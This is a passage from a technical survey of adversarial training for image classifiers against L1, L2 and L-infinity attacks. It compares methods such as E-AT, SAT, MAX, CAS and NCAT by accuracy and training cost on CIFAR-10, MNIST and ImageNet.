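| 16/255 | 12 | 0.87 | 69.4 | 58.7 | 85% |

The share of correct answers that survive L2 attacks generally rises slowly with the hull radius, with no jump where the radius passes 0.5. L2 accuracy is highest in the middle of the table, because training at larger radii lowers clean accuracy.

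The hull radius in the first row is well below 0.5, so even a linear classifier would have no guarantee. But MAX, which includes L2 attacks, reached only 63.6% under L2 at the same radii, slightly less than E-AT. A hull radius below eps_2 therefore suggests that a network may need L2 training, but doesn't prove it.

### Raising the L2 radius on CIFAR-10

Jiang and Singh also kept eps_1 and eps_inf at their standard values and varied eps_2. E-AT never uses eps_2 in training, so the four E-AT networks were trained the same way and differ only through random variation. Their L2 accuracies show how a typical E-AT network performs as L2 attacks grow stronger.

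| eps_2 in the test | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 41.3 | 75.6 | 52.9 | 40.5 |
| 0.75 | 41.2 | 57.6 | 53.0 | 40.5 |
| 1.0 | 41.0 | 47.3 | 52.8 | 40.3 |
| 1.5 | 41.0 | 25.5 | 52.9 | 25.5 |

L2 accuracy falls steadily as eps_2 grows, with no sudden drop at the hull radius of 0.61. Union accuracy barely changes until eps_2 exceeds 1.0, then drops by 15 points. By linear interpolation between the last two rows, L2 becomes the weakest norm at an eps_2 of about 1.15.

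At eps_2 = 1.0, almost every image that fails under L2 attacks also fails under another norm. Accuracy under L2 attacks is 47.3%, but union accuracy is only 0.7 points below L-infinity accuracy, so at most 0.7% of images withstand L-infinity attacks and fail under L2. These figures do not show whether the network withstands L2 attacks about as well as it would if it had trained on them, because training on L2 attacks of size 1.0 might have given far higher accuracy than 47.3%. This uncertainty matters to someone who expects mostly L2 attacks, but not to someone who cares only about union accuracy.

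Both claims fail at eps_2 = 1.5, a setting that Jin and colleagues still used in 2026. MAX, trained from scratch with L2 attacks of that size, kept 35.7% accuracy under L2 and 35.6% on the union, ten points more than E-AT. However, its clean accuracy was lower, at 74.6% compared with E-AT's 83.5%, and each epoch took 2.8 times as long. When Jiang and Singh instead fine-tuned networks that were already robust to L-infinity, the union gap shrank to five points, with 36.6% for MAX and 31.5% for E-AT.

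### MNIST

On MNIST, the hull radius of about 1.7 is smaller than the tested L2 radius of 2, so Croce and Hein expected E-AT to have some trouble with L2. They compared it with stochastic adversarial training (SAT), which, unlike E-AT, trains on L2 because it picks one of the three norms at random for each batch. The figures are averages over several runs.

| Training | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
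|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 62.0 | 65.7 | 61.3 | 53.9 |
| E-AT | 69.0 | 56.4 | 61.1 | 50.6 |
| L2 training, then 5 epochs of E-AT at larger radii | 60.6 | 65.9 | 63.8 | 56.2 |

E-AT trails SAT by nine points under L2 attacks, and L2 is E-AT's weakest norm. The 3.3-point gap in union accuracy is less certain, because E-AT's union accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.9 points between runs and the two methods' best runs were only 0.9 points apart (54.4% and 55.3%).

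The last row shows Croce and Hein's remedy. They raised the training radii to eps_inf = 0.33 and eps_1 = 14, which lifts the hull radius to 2.16, and started from a network already trained on L2 attacks. The best run reached a union accuracy of 57.5%. Because of that starting network, the result does not show that larger radii can replace L2 attacks. When Croce and Hein trained from scratch with the larger radii, union accuracy got worse, perhaps because the task had become too hard to learn.

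The small shortfall in the hull radius may not fully explain the L2 failures. MNIST images are mostly black, and Tramèr and Boneh found that networks trained on L-infinity attacks exploit this by learning a first layer that ignores pixel values below a threshold of about eps_inf. An L-infinity attack can't lift a black pixel past the threshold, but an L2 or L1 attack can, by concentrating its perturbation on fewer pixels. The network's loss then resembles a step function, flat at first and then suddenly higher.

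A step function is highly nonlinear, so the theorem is a poor guide to a network that relies on thresholds. In Croce and Hein's experiments, networks trained on L-infinity attacks alone had 8.4% accuracy under L2 attacks on MNIST, compared with 59.7% on CIFAR-10. E-AT uses the same L-infinity attacks part of the time, so networks trained with it may learn similar thresholds, but nobody has inspected their filters for them.

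Thresholds also make weak evaluations misleading. The gradient is zero below the threshold, so gradient attacks cannot use it to find which pixels to change. Tramèr and Boneh discovered the problem by using gradient-free attacks. Croce and Hein therefore used the full AutoAttack suite on MNIST, whereas on CIFAR-10 they used only its two versions of APGD.

### Why a deep network might behave like a linear one

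Croce and Hein based their conjecture on the piecewise linearity of ReLU networks. Piecewise linearity can't explain their main CIFAR-10 results, because those networks used softplus. It also doesn't explain the results for the ImageNet transformers, because attention layers are not piecewise linear.

A more plausible explanation is that the networks are nearly linear close to each image, whatever their activation function. Adversarial training would contribute to this, since it tends to reduce the curvature of a network's loss around training images. The explanation can also hold for networks that use softplus, because a smooth function can be almost straight over a short distance.

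Tramèr and Boneh tested near-linearity more directly. They trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with MAX, using only L1 and L-infinity attacks, and then attacked it with mixtures that split the budget between the two norms. Against a linear classifier, such mixtures would be no more effective than attacks using one norm at a time. The network's accuracy fell from 61.1% on the union to 58.0% under mixed attacks, close to the linear prediction of no drop. By contrast, mixing L-infinity perturbations with small rotations and shifts, which the linear result does not cover, lowered another network's accuracy by almost ten points.

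The small MMR-Universal networks, which Croce and Hein trained in 2019 to be linear near each image, also fit the explanation. On CIFAR-10, their certified accuracy was 46.4% for L2, 36.6% for L1 and 36.2% for L-infinity. L2 also had the highest certified accuracy on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and a set of German traffic signs. One would expect this, because the L2 radii were below the hull radius in all four cases. However, the networks and radii are too small to show whether a large network is equally linear at the standard radii.

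### A check before dropping L2 attacks

Anyone who wants to save the cost of L2 attacks can first compare eps_2 with √(eps_1 × eps_inf). If eps_2 is clearly smaller, as on CIFAR-10 at the standard radii, the published results favour leaving L2 out. If it is larger or about equal, they point in different directions, and a measurement is worth more than the formula:

1. Train a network on L1 and L-infinity attacks only. A small network or a short run will do for a first look.
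2. Attack about 1,000 held-out images in all three norms at the radii that matter, including at least one attack that does not use gradients.
3. Count the images that withstand both the L1 and the L-infinity attacks but fail under L2.

Dividing that count by the number of images gives exactly the union accuracy that the network loses to L2. Training on L2 attacks can't raise union accuracy by more than this unless it also improves robustness in the other norms. If L2 attacks matter in their own right, the L2 accuracy from the same test needs checking separately, since it can be poor even when the count is close to zero.

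The gradient attacks in this test take little compute. A 100-step attack on 1,000 images in each of the three norms takes 300,000 forward and backward passes on single images, while one epoch of ten-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes 550,000. With 1,000 images, a difference of a few images is noise, and union accuracy on CIFAR-10 varies by 0.7 to 0.8 points (7 or 8 images) between runs, so a count below about ten gives little reason to spend compute on L2 attacks. For E-AT on CIFAR-10 at eps_2 = 1.5, the count would have been around 150.

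## Training on one attack per batch

Leaving out L2 attacks cuts MAX's computation by about a third. Running only one attack on each batch, with its norm picked at random, cuts it more. A training run has thousands of batches, so it still includes attacks in every norm.

With one attack per batch, each batch takes as much compute as in single-norm training, however many norms the trainer wants to cover. If the trainer runs every attack on every batch, compute grows in proportion to the number of attacks, as Maini and colleagues point out.

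### SAT: an even draw from three norms

Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2021), in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, proposed the simplest version, stochastic adversarial training (SAT). For each batch, the trainer:

1. draws L1, L2 or L-infinity, each with probability 1/3;
2. attacks every image in the batch in that norm;
3. updates the weights on the perturbed images.

SAT is closely related to AVG. Let g_p be the gradient of the training loss, with respect to the weights, on a batch perturbed in the Lp norm. AVG adds up all three gradients, while SAT uses one of them, so at any given weights

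    average SAT gradient  =  (g_1 + g_2 + g_inf) / 3

On average, SAT therefore moves the weights in the same direction as AVG, but with more noise at each step. The noise is modest over an epoch, since CIFAR-10 has 391 batches of 128 images and each norm gets about 130 batches, give or take 9. Madaan and colleagues conjectured that training has to cover the whole threat model but need not use all the perturbations at once.

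They tested this with a Wide ResNet-28-10, a much larger network than ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. "Mean" is the average of the accuracies under L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks.

| Training | CIFAR-10 mean | CIFAR-10 union | Hours | SVHN mean | SVHN union | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 54.6 | 35.0 | 5.5 | 51.0 | 26.2 | 7.6 |
| AVG | 53.7 | 34.1 | 16.9 | 45.9 | 20.4 | 24.1 |
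| MAX | 54.1 | 39.7 | 16.3 | 44.7 | 28.8 | 22.7 |
| MSD | 53.6 | 42.7 | 16.7 | 44.0 | 34.1 | 23.7 |

SAT did at least as well as AVG on both datasets and took a third of the time. It had the highest mean accuracy of the four, but its union accuracy was almost eight points below MSD's. Madaan and colleagues saw SAT mainly as a fast base for their own method, which adds learned noise to recover some of the lost robustness. Their L1 radius was about 7.8 and they didn't use the L1 version of APGD, so these figures aren't comparable with those at the standard radii.

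Some attacks are slower than others, so "the same cost as single-norm training" here means the average of the single-norm times. On CIFAR-10, single-norm training took 4.5 hours for L-infinity, 3.7 for L2 and 8.1 for L1. SAT took almost exactly the average of these, which is 5.4 hours, and MAX took exactly their sum, 16.3 hours.

### E-AT: a weighted draw from two norms

Unlike SAT, Croce and Hein's E-AT leaves out L2, since robustness to L1 and L-infinity largely provides L2 robustness at the standard radii. It also adjusts the odds between the two remaining norms during training, giving more batches to the norm in which the network makes more mistakes.

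The trainer keeps two running averages, rerr_1 and rerr_inf. Each is the share of training images that the network gets wrong under that norm's attack, and both start afresh every epoch. For each batch, the trainer:

1. draws L1 or L-infinity, where the probability of norm p is

        P(p)  =  rerr_p / (rerr_1 + rerr_inf)

2. runs APGD for ten steps in that norm's ball, on every image in the batch;
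3. updates the weights on the perturbed images;
4. adds the batch's error to the running average for the norm just used, and leaves the other average alone.

The last step needs no extra attack, because the network has already classified the perturbed images during the weight update. Just after a reset there are no errors to put into the formula, so a program needs starting values. Equal values would give each norm the same chance of being chosen.

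Suppose the starting point is a ResNet-18 that someone has already trained against L-infinity attacks. It gets 92% of images wrong under L1 attacks and 52% wrong under L-infinity attacks, so

    P(L1)     =  0.92 / (0.92 + 0.52)  =  0.64
    P(L-inf)  =  0.52 / (0.92 + 0.52)  =  0.36

At these odds, an epoch of 391 batches would contain about 250 L1 batches and 141 L-infinity batches. After a few epochs of E-AT, the errors are 0.51 for L1 and 0.56 for L-infinity. Now

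    P(L1)     =  0.51 / (0.51 + 0.56)  =  0.48
    P(L-inf)  =  0.56 / (0.51 + 0.56)  =  0.52

and the split is about 186 to 205. L1 has gone from the weaker norm to the slightly stronger one, and the draw has followed. (These are errors on test images. The running averages use training images, on which the errors are usually lower, but only their ratio matters.)

Croce and Hein weight the draw this way because the union error depends mostly on the worst norm. But the weighting is mild, since a norm with twice the error of the other gets two thirds of the batches, and a norm drops out only if its error reaches zero.

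Removing L2 doesn't necessarily make an epoch faster. On ImageNet, where L1 attacks are by far the slowest, an epoch of E-AT took Croce and Hein 13.5 hours, close to the midpoint between the times for L-infinity and L1 training. By the same averaging, an epoch of SAT should take about 10.7 hours, because a third of its batches would use the quick L2 attack. The reason to choose E-AT over SAT therefore has to be accuracy.

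### Results from scratch

Croce and Hein trained networks from random weights on CIFAR-10 at the standard radii. The figure after ± is the standard deviation between runs. For ResNet-18:

| Training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity | L1 | Mean of three norms | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 83.9 | 40.7 | 54.0 | 54.2 | 40.4 ± 0.7 | 161 |
| E-AT | 81.9 | 43.0 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 42.4 ± 0.7 | 160 |
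| AVG | 84.6 | 40.8 | 52.1 | 53.8 | 40.1 ± 0.8 | 479 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 44.9 | 49.5 | 53.4 | 43.9 ± 0.8 | 306 |
| MAX | 80.4 | 45.7 | 48.6 | 53.4 | 44.0 ± 0.7 | 466 |

For WideResNet-28-10:

| Training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity | L1 | Mean of three norms | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 80.5 | 45.9 | 55.9 | 56.2 | 45.7 ± 0.6 | 925 |
| E-AT | 79.9 | 46.6 | 56.0 | 56.3 | 46.4 ± 0.3 | 921 |
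| AVG | 82.5 | 45.4 | 55.0 | 56.1 | 45.1 ± 1.1 | 2,771 |
| MSD | 80.6 | 48.0 | 51.7 | 55.1 | 46.9 ± 0.1 | 1,554 |
| MAX | 79.9 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 54.6 | 47.4 ± 0.8 | 2,479 |

On ResNet-18, E-AT takes about a third of MAX's training time and half of MSD's, and its union accuracy is about 1.6 points lower. On the larger network, its union accuracy is 1.0 point lower than MAX's and 0.5 points lower than MSD's. Croce and Hein trained the larger network for 30 epochs, which comes to 7.7 hours for E-AT, 13.0 for MSD and 20.7 for MAX.

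E-AT leads SAT by two points on ResNet-18, clearly more than the variation between runs. On the larger network it leads by only 0.7 points, about SAT's standard deviation, so the evidence there is weak. SAT and AVG again have nearly the same union accuracy, as one would expect from their gradients. AVG uses three times the compute but seems to improve only clean accuracy, by 0.7 points on ResNet-18 and 2.0 on the larger network.

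The comparison with MAX and MSD isn't quite even, because Croce and Hein trained SAT and E-AT with APGD but trained AVG, MAX and MSD with plain PGD, using SLIDE for L1. Training with better attacks might have raised the accuracy of the methods that need more compute, particularly for L1, and so widened their lead over E-AT.

Results on MNIST show how large such differences in training can be. Croce and Hein measured union accuracies of 21.1%, 20.3% and 48.7% for the AVG, MAX and MSD networks that Maini and colleagues had released. All three were below the averages for Croce and Hein's own SAT and E-AT networks, which were trained with the newer L1 attack. Because the training attacks differed, this comparison doesn't show that a random draw is better than MAX on MNIST.

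### Why a random draw loses on the union but not on the mean

According to Jiang and Singh, SAT and E-AT trail the worst-case methods because they don't always train on the strongest attack in the union. SAT trains on the strongest attack an estimated third of the time. An even draw between L1 and L-infinity does so an estimated half of the time, since L2 is almost never the strongest. MAX always trains on the strongest attack it has found. Union accuracy on ResNet-18 rises in the same order, from 40.4% to 42.4% to 44.0%.

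The overall mix of norms probably matters as well. L-infinity perturbations make up 33% of SAT's training images and about 75 to 80% of MAX's. E-AT's share should be near 55% late in training, if its test errors of 0.57 for L-infinity and 0.47 for L1 are a fair guide. As the share rises from SAT to E-AT to MAX, L-infinity accuracy on ResNet-18 goes up (40.7%, 43.0%, 45.7%) and L1 accuracy goes down (54.0%, 53.0%, 48.6%). All three methods have their lowest accuracy on L-infinity, and union accuracy can't be higher than that.

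Much of E-AT's L1 robustness therefore does not raise its union accuracy. Its L1 accuracy is 10.6 points above its union accuracy, so at least 10.6% of test images withstand L1 attacks but fail in another norm. For MAX the figure is 4.6%. These images still count towards L1 accuracy, and so towards the mean. This is how SAT and E-AT can match MAX on the mean on ResNet-18, where the 0.8-point difference is within the noise. It is also how they can beat MAX by more than 1.5 points on the larger network, where the standard deviations are 0.3 to 0.5.

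Jiang and Singh's results at a smaller L-infinity radius, 2/255, show the same pattern with the norms reversed. Accuracy is now lowest under L1 attacks, where E-AT reaches 55.4% and MAX reaches 56.4%. Each method's union accuracy equals its L1 accuracy. Under L-infinity attacks, which no longer limit union accuracy, E-AT reaches 73.3% and MAX reaches 72.1%.

If the mix of norms explains most of the gap, a trainer could close most of it at the standard radii, without extra computation, by using L-infinity for about three batches in four. A different mix won't help much if MAX's advantage comes from choosing the worst norm separately for each image. Croce and Hein's from-scratch comparison covers only even and error-weighted sampling, so it can't show which explanation is right.

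### Does the weighting help?

Croce and Hein also ran E-AT choosing between L1 and L-infinity with equal probability. The table compares union accuracies. The networks in the last three rows are ResNet-18s that were already robust in one norm and were then trained for three more epochs.

| Setting | Even draw | Error-weighted draw |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 from scratch | 42.4 ± 0.6 | 42.4 ± 0.7 |
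| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 from scratch | 45.1 ± 0.7 | 46.4 ± 0.3 |
| MNIST, small network from scratch | 45.9 ± 4.4 | 50.6 ± 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10, starting from L-infinity | 42.2 ± 0.3 | 42.2 ± 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, starting from L2 | 38.9 ± 0.8 | 39.4 ± 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10, starting from L1 | 39.6 ± 0.5 | 40.3 ± 0.3 |

The even draw never does better, but only the differences of 1.3 points on WideResNet-28-10 and 0.7 points when starting from L1 look larger than the noise. The MNIST difference is the largest, at 4.7 points, but runs of the same method varied by about as much.

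Unsurprisingly, the weighting makes no difference on ResNet-18 trained from scratch. An untrained network gets about 90% of images wrong under either attack, so both attacks are about equally likely to be drawn at first, and by the end of training the split is probably still no wider than 55 to 45. The probabilities should be almost the same on WideResNet-28-10, which makes the gain there harder to explain and is a reason to treat it with some caution.

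In fine-tuning, whether the weighting helps seems to depend on which norm the network is already robust to. A network that starts with L1 robustness gets 78% of images wrong under L-infinity attacks and 40% under L1, so about two thirds of the early batches use L-infinity. Croce and Hein suggest this helps because L-infinity is the hardest norm to learn. When the network starts with L-infinity robustness, most of the early batches use L1 instead. L-infinity is still the weakest norm at the end, so the extra L1 training does not improve robustness to the union of the attacks.

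The weighting takes no additional compute, so there is little reason to skip it. However, the from-scratch E-AT figures in Jiang and Singh's main ResNet-18 comparison come from the even draw.

### Choosing among many attacks

Three Lp norms are only a small part of what an attacker could do, and covering more attacks without extra computation becomes more valuable as the list of attacks grows. Croce and Hein tested their WideResNet-28-10 networks on eight other attacks, including small patches, coloured frames, and artificial fog and snow placed to do the most damage. E-AT classified 15.9% of 1,000 images correctly under all eight, MAX 15.3% and SAT 13.8%, while the best single-norm network reached 8.6%. With a different set of six attacks, Jiang and Singh found MAX ahead of E-AT, 24.4% to 21.9%. Neither method is consistently better, and all these accuracies are low. The obvious response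 is to train on such attacks directly.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Adversarial Sampling* (CAS), fine-tune an already robust network on one attack per batch. They use 21 attacks, one for each of the three Lp norms and 18 others, such as fog, blur and elastic distortion. Before designing CAS, they fine-tuned a network on one attack at a time, for three epochs each, and measured the effect on 11 attacks. Robustness to the attack used in training mostly rose, but averaged over all pairs of training attack and measured attack, robustness fell by about 1.3 points. A sampling rule based only on each attack's own error, like E-AT's, cannot account for this interference.

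CAS treats the choice of attack as a multi-armed bandit problem. In the textbook version, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide the plays between machines that have paid well and machines that are still largely untested. In CAS, each attack is a machine, and the payout is the gain in robustness from training on it. This reward has two parts:

    own gain of v      =  − w_v × slope of log L_v over a recent window
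    effect on others   =  Σ over k ≠ v of   w_k × s(v,k) × log( L_k before / L_k now )

L_v is the loss under attack v, and w_v is a weight that the user sets according to how much the attack matters. The own gain is positive when the loss under v has been falling. To estimate the effect on another attack k, the trainer compares the losses from the two most recent batches that used k and divides the difference among the attacks used in between. Attack v's share is s(v,k).

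Suppose the loss under L-infinity attacks rises from 1.50 to 1.60 between two L-infinity batches, and the trainer used L1 three times and fog once in between. The logarithm of 1.50/1.60 is −0.065. The trainer assigns three quarters of this (−0.048) to L1 and one quarter (−0.016) to fog, and multiplies both by the weight for L-infinity. This split is crude, since fog may have caused the whole increase, but it uses only losses that training has already produced.

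The trainer then turns the total reward R_v into a probability:

    score_v  =  exp(α × R_v)  +  sqrt( 2 log N / N_v )
    P(v)     =  w_v × score_v / (sum of w × score over all attacks)

N_v is the number of batches that have used attack v, and N is the total over all attacks. The square root comes from upper confidence bound (UCB), a standard bandit algorithm, and favours attacks the trainer has seldom used. The constant α, which Wang and colleagues set to 10, controls how strongly rewards affect the draw. With all weights at 1, the blame in the example would multiply the first term of the score by 0.62 for L1 and by 0.85 for fog.

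Wang and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18 networks for ten epochs and extended SAT, E-AT and AVG to the same 21 attacks. On CIFAR-10 they gave each Lp attack a weight of 6 and each non-Lp attack a weight of 1. The accuracies below are for CIFAR-10, and the times are averages over three datasets.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Weighted mean, all 21 attacks | Mean, three Lp attacks | Mean, 18 other attacks | Seconds |
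|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 84.6 | 51.4 ± 0.4 | 53.8 | 49.0 | 2,387 |
| E-AT | 83.6 | 51.5 ± 0.3 | 52.9 | 50.1 | 2,391 |
| AVG | 84.6 | 51.5 ± 0.2 | 53.5 | 49.5 | 47,241 |
| CAS | 85.3 | 51.8 ± 0.4 | 52.9 | 50.7 | 2,408 |

AVG takes almost 20 times as long to train as the methods that use one attack per batch and is no more accurate. CAS's bookkeeping adds less than 1% to training time.

The gains in robustness are small. CAS leads by 0.3 points on the weighted mean for CIFAR-10, less than the standard deviation between runs, and by 0.4 on CIFAR-100. On SVHN, where Wang and colleagues gave the higher weight to snow, blur and fog, it has a more convincing lead of 1.4 points (57.8% against 56.3%). Most of that gain seems to come from tracking the effect on other attacks. Without this part of the reward, accuracy on SVHN falls to 55.8%, below E-AT, whereas removing the UCB term lowers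 accuracy by only 0.2 points.

CAS also includes the loss on clean images in training, with a share of one ninth, which may account for some of its clean accuracy. Raising the share to one half increased clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 86.0% but reduced the weighted mean to 50.4%.

These experiments give no reason to prefer CAS if only L1, L2 and L-infinity matter. Its mean over the three norms on CIFAR-10 is 0.9 points below SAT's, and Wang and colleagues don't report union accuracy. They also compared CAS with E-AT on MultiRobustBench, a public benchmark that covers many attacks at several strengths. With the same ResNet-18 architecture and nearly equal compute, CAS scored 51.9 and E-AT scored 52.2.

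## Using fewer attack steps

SAT and E-AT run only one attack per batch, but if that attack takes ten gradient steps, each batch still requires 11 pairs of forward and backward passes, including the weight update. A single-step attack would reduce this to two. However, L1 attacks need many steps to find strong perturbations, and networks trained on single-step attacks often withstand only those attacks.

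### Why L1 attacks need more steps

An L-infinity step changes every pixel value, while the steepest L1 step changes only the one with the largest gradient. Because pixel values are bounded, the best L1 step usually changes more than one. The attacker pushes the value with the largest gradient to its limit, then the value with the next largest, and so on until the total change reaches eps_1. Croce and Hein derived this step in *Mind the Box* and calculated that it changes slightly more than 2 × eps_1 values when pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, since each value then has room to move by one half on average. For CIFAR-10 that is about 25 values, or 0.8% of the image. At the ImageNet radius of 255 it is about 511 out of 150,528, or 0.3%.

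One such step would be enough if the loss were linear, but a real network's loss is nonlinear, so after the first 25 values have changed, a different set may look better. An attack that changes 25 values at a time needs many steps to try other sets. L1-APGD therefore starts by changing many values per step, then changes fewer. In evaluation, its first steps change a fifth of all values. At each checkpoint, it counts the values changed in the best perturbation so far and divides by 1.5 to set how many values the next steps change. By the end, a step changes roughly 2 × eps_1 values.

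With 25 steps, L1-APGD beat earlier L1 attacks that used 100. Training still usually uses more steps for L1 than for other norms. Madaan and colleagues used 20 steps for L1 and 10 for the other norms, which helps explain why their L1 training took almost twice as long as their L-infinity training.

On ImageNet, Croce and Hein's epochs took about 20 hours with 15 L1 steps, 6 hours with 5 L-infinity steps and 13.5 hours with E-AT. The L-infinity training used 6 pairs of forward and backward passes, five for the attack and one for the weight update, so each pair took about an hour. At that speed, the 16 pairs for L1 would take 16 hours. The other 4 hours probably come from slower steps, since an L1 attack has to sort the values by size. On CIFAR-10, where both attacks had ten steps, L1 training took 29% longer than L-infinity training.

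Most of the extra time for L1 on ImageNet therefore comes from the number of steps. By the same rough count, an epoch with single-step attacks in both norms would take a little over 2 hours.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The simplest single-step attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an L-infinity step of size eps_inf. Training on it often works well at first, but then, within a few epochs, accuracy under multi-step attacks drops to almost zero, a collapse known as catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under FGSM rises at the same time, sometimes above clean accuracy, so someone who tests only with FGSM sees an improvement.

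Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, link the collapse of networks during FGSM training to the fixed size of the attack. FGSM always moves an image the same distance, so the network can lower its loss at that distance without lowering it at shorter ones. They used FGSM at other sizes to attack a network that had collapsed during training at 8/255. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, despite the smaller perturbation. A multi-step attack recomputes the gradient along the way and can find the region where the network is weak.

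The risk of collapse depends on the norm. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) found that single-step L-infinity training collapsed at 8/255 while L2 training remained stable, though they used only a quarter of the standard L2 radius. L1 is harder still, because even ten-step training with plain PGD can collapse. Croce and Hein suspect that PGD's L1 perturbations all change a similar number of input values, and that the network overfits to this pattern. Ten-step training with L1-APGD, which varies that number, did not collapse.

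Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, also blame overfitting to sparse perturbations. So single-step training is known to collapse in the two norms that matter most for union accuracy.

### How NCAT works

Sriramanan, Gor and Feizi (2022), in *Toward Efficient Robust Training against Union of ℓp Threat Models*, developed nuclear curriculum adversarial training (NCAT) to avoid this collapse. It builds on NuAT, an earlier single-step method for L-infinity. Write X for a batch of images, Y for their labels, Δ for the perturbations, f(X) for the table of class scores with one row per image, and CE for cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The attack and the weight update then use two slightly different objectives:

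    attack raises:    CE( f(X + Δ), Y )  +  λ ‖ f(X + Δ) − f(X) ‖_*
    update lowers:    CE( f(X), Y )      +  λ ‖ f(X + Δ) − f(X) ‖_*

The second term measures how much the perturbations change the scores, and λ sets its weight. The model therefore learns the labels from clean images and becomes robust by keeping its scores steady when the images are perturbed.

The nuclear norm, written ‖·‖_*, is the sum of a matrix's singular values. It is larger when the rows point in different directions. For two images, the norm is √2 (about 1.41) if the perturbations raise the same class's score by 1 for both images, and 2 if they raise a different class's score by 1 for each. The attack therefore favours varied perturbations within each batch.

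For each batch, the trainer:

1. takes the current radii from the curriculum, which raises them steadily from zero to their full values and holds them there for the last ten epochs (λ rises in step with them);
2. picks L1 or L-infinity, each for half of the batches;
3. adds small random noise to the images and computes the gradient of the attack objective once;
4. takes one full-size step, which for L-infinity follows the gradient's signs and for L1 pushes values to their limits in order of gradient size until the budget runs out;
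5. clips the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 and updates the weights;
6. adds the new weights to a running average, which becomes the final network.

The loss is nearly linear at small radii, so a single step is close to the best attack. The curriculum lets the network become smooth at those radii before moving to larger ones. In the supplementary material, Sriramanan and colleagues compare NCAT-L1, the version that uses only L1 attacks, with single-step L1 training that has no curriculum. All the networks are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10.

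| Single-step L1 training | Clean accuracy | L1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a random start, adapted to L1 | 89.9 | 0.0 |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.8 | 32.5 |
| NuAT, adapted to L1 | 92.8 | 1.2 |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 81.2 | 36.1 |
| NCAT-L1 | 80.6 | 55.5 |

Stopping early preserves some robustness, but far less than the curriculum adds. Adding the curriculum to FGSM delayed collapse but did not prevent it. NCAT did not collapse in any of five runs, and its union accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points.

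### NCAT's accuracy on CIFAR-10

The table compares NCAT with Croce and Hein's results for the multi-step methods, all trained from scratch and tested at the standard radii. NCAT+ uses a larger λ.

| Training | Attack steps per batch | ResNet-18 clean | ResNet-18 union | WideResNet-28-10 clean | WideResNet-28-10 union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCAT | 1 | 80.3 | 42.6 | 81.5 | 44.6 |
| NCAT+ | 1 | 77.5 | 43.7 | – | – |
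| SAT | 10 | 83.9 | 40.4 | 80.5 | 45.7 |
| E-AT | 10 | 81.9 | 42.4 | 79.9 | 46.4 |
| MSD | 10 | 81.1 | 43.9 | 80.6 | 46.9 |
| MAX | 30 | 80.4 | 44.0 | 79.9 | 47.4 |

On ResNet-18, NCAT matches E-AT's union accuracy and trails MAX by 1.4 points. NCAT+ nearly closes that gap but loses 2.8 points of clean accuracy. On the larger network, NCAT falls behind every multi-step method, including AVG (45.1%). Croce and Hein used a different training loss for their larger networks, which may explain part of the difference.

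Weight averaging may give NCAT an advantage in this comparison, since Croce and Hein don't list it among their training settings. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) added it to ordinary multi-step training against a single threat model. Accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 rose from 44.3% to 50.5%, with almost no extra training time. If MAX or E-AT gained a third as much, they would be clearly ahead of NCAT on ResNet-18 too.

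NCAT's accuracy is more even across the norms than E-AT's. On ResNet-18, NCAT reaches 46.9% under L1 and 46.0% under L-infinity, compared with E-AT's 53.0% and 43.0%. This may be why extra L-infinity batches don't help NCAT. When Sriramanan and colleagues raised the share of L-infinity batches from 50% to 60%, union accuracy fell from 42.5% to 42.0%, and at 40% it was 42.4%. Running single-step attacks in all three norms on every batch tripled the attack computation and lowered union accuracy to 40.4%.

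### How much time NCAT saves

Sriramanan and colleagues report cost in attack steps, not hours, and they overstate the saving. They list 50 steps for MSD and 13.3 for SAT, as in the original papers, but the accuracies they list beside them come from Croce and Hein's versions, which used ten steps.

Counting attack steps also leaves out other computation. NCAT runs the network on the noisy, perturbed and clean images, so each batch takes at least three forward and three backward passes, compared with 11 of each for E-AT. NCAT also trains for longer, with 100 epochs on ResNet-18 compared with Croce and Hein's 80, and 50 on WideResNet-28-10 compared with their 30.

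The saving is smaller still when measured in training time. Sriramanan and colleagues report that NCAT takes as much computation as NuAT, and Pan and Yao found that NuAT took 42% as long as multi-step training over the same number of epochs. If that ratio carries over, a full run of NCAT would take about half as long as E-AT on ResNet-18 and about 70% as long on WideResNet-28-10. Compared with MAX, it would take less than a fifth of the time on ResNet-18 and about a quarter on WideResNet-28-10.

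### ImageNet-100

Sriramanan and colleagues also used NCAT to train a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. It reached a union accuracy of 41.5% and a clean accuracy of 63.9%. The best multi-step network in their comparison, a larger ResNet-50 trained on perturbed images chosen to look similar to the originals, had a union accuracy of 37.8% and a clean accuracy of 72.6%.

This shows that the method works on full-size photographs, but not that it matches MAX, MSD or E-AT, because the comparison includes none of them. The L2 radius was about 4.7, more than twice the hull radius of 2, so training on L1 and L-infinity would not guarantee L2 robustness even for a linear classifier. Accuracy was indeed lowest against L2 attacks, at 41.9%, but it was 45.7% against L-infinity attacks, so L2 attacks lowered union accuracy by at most 4.2 points.

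### Checks for hidden gradients

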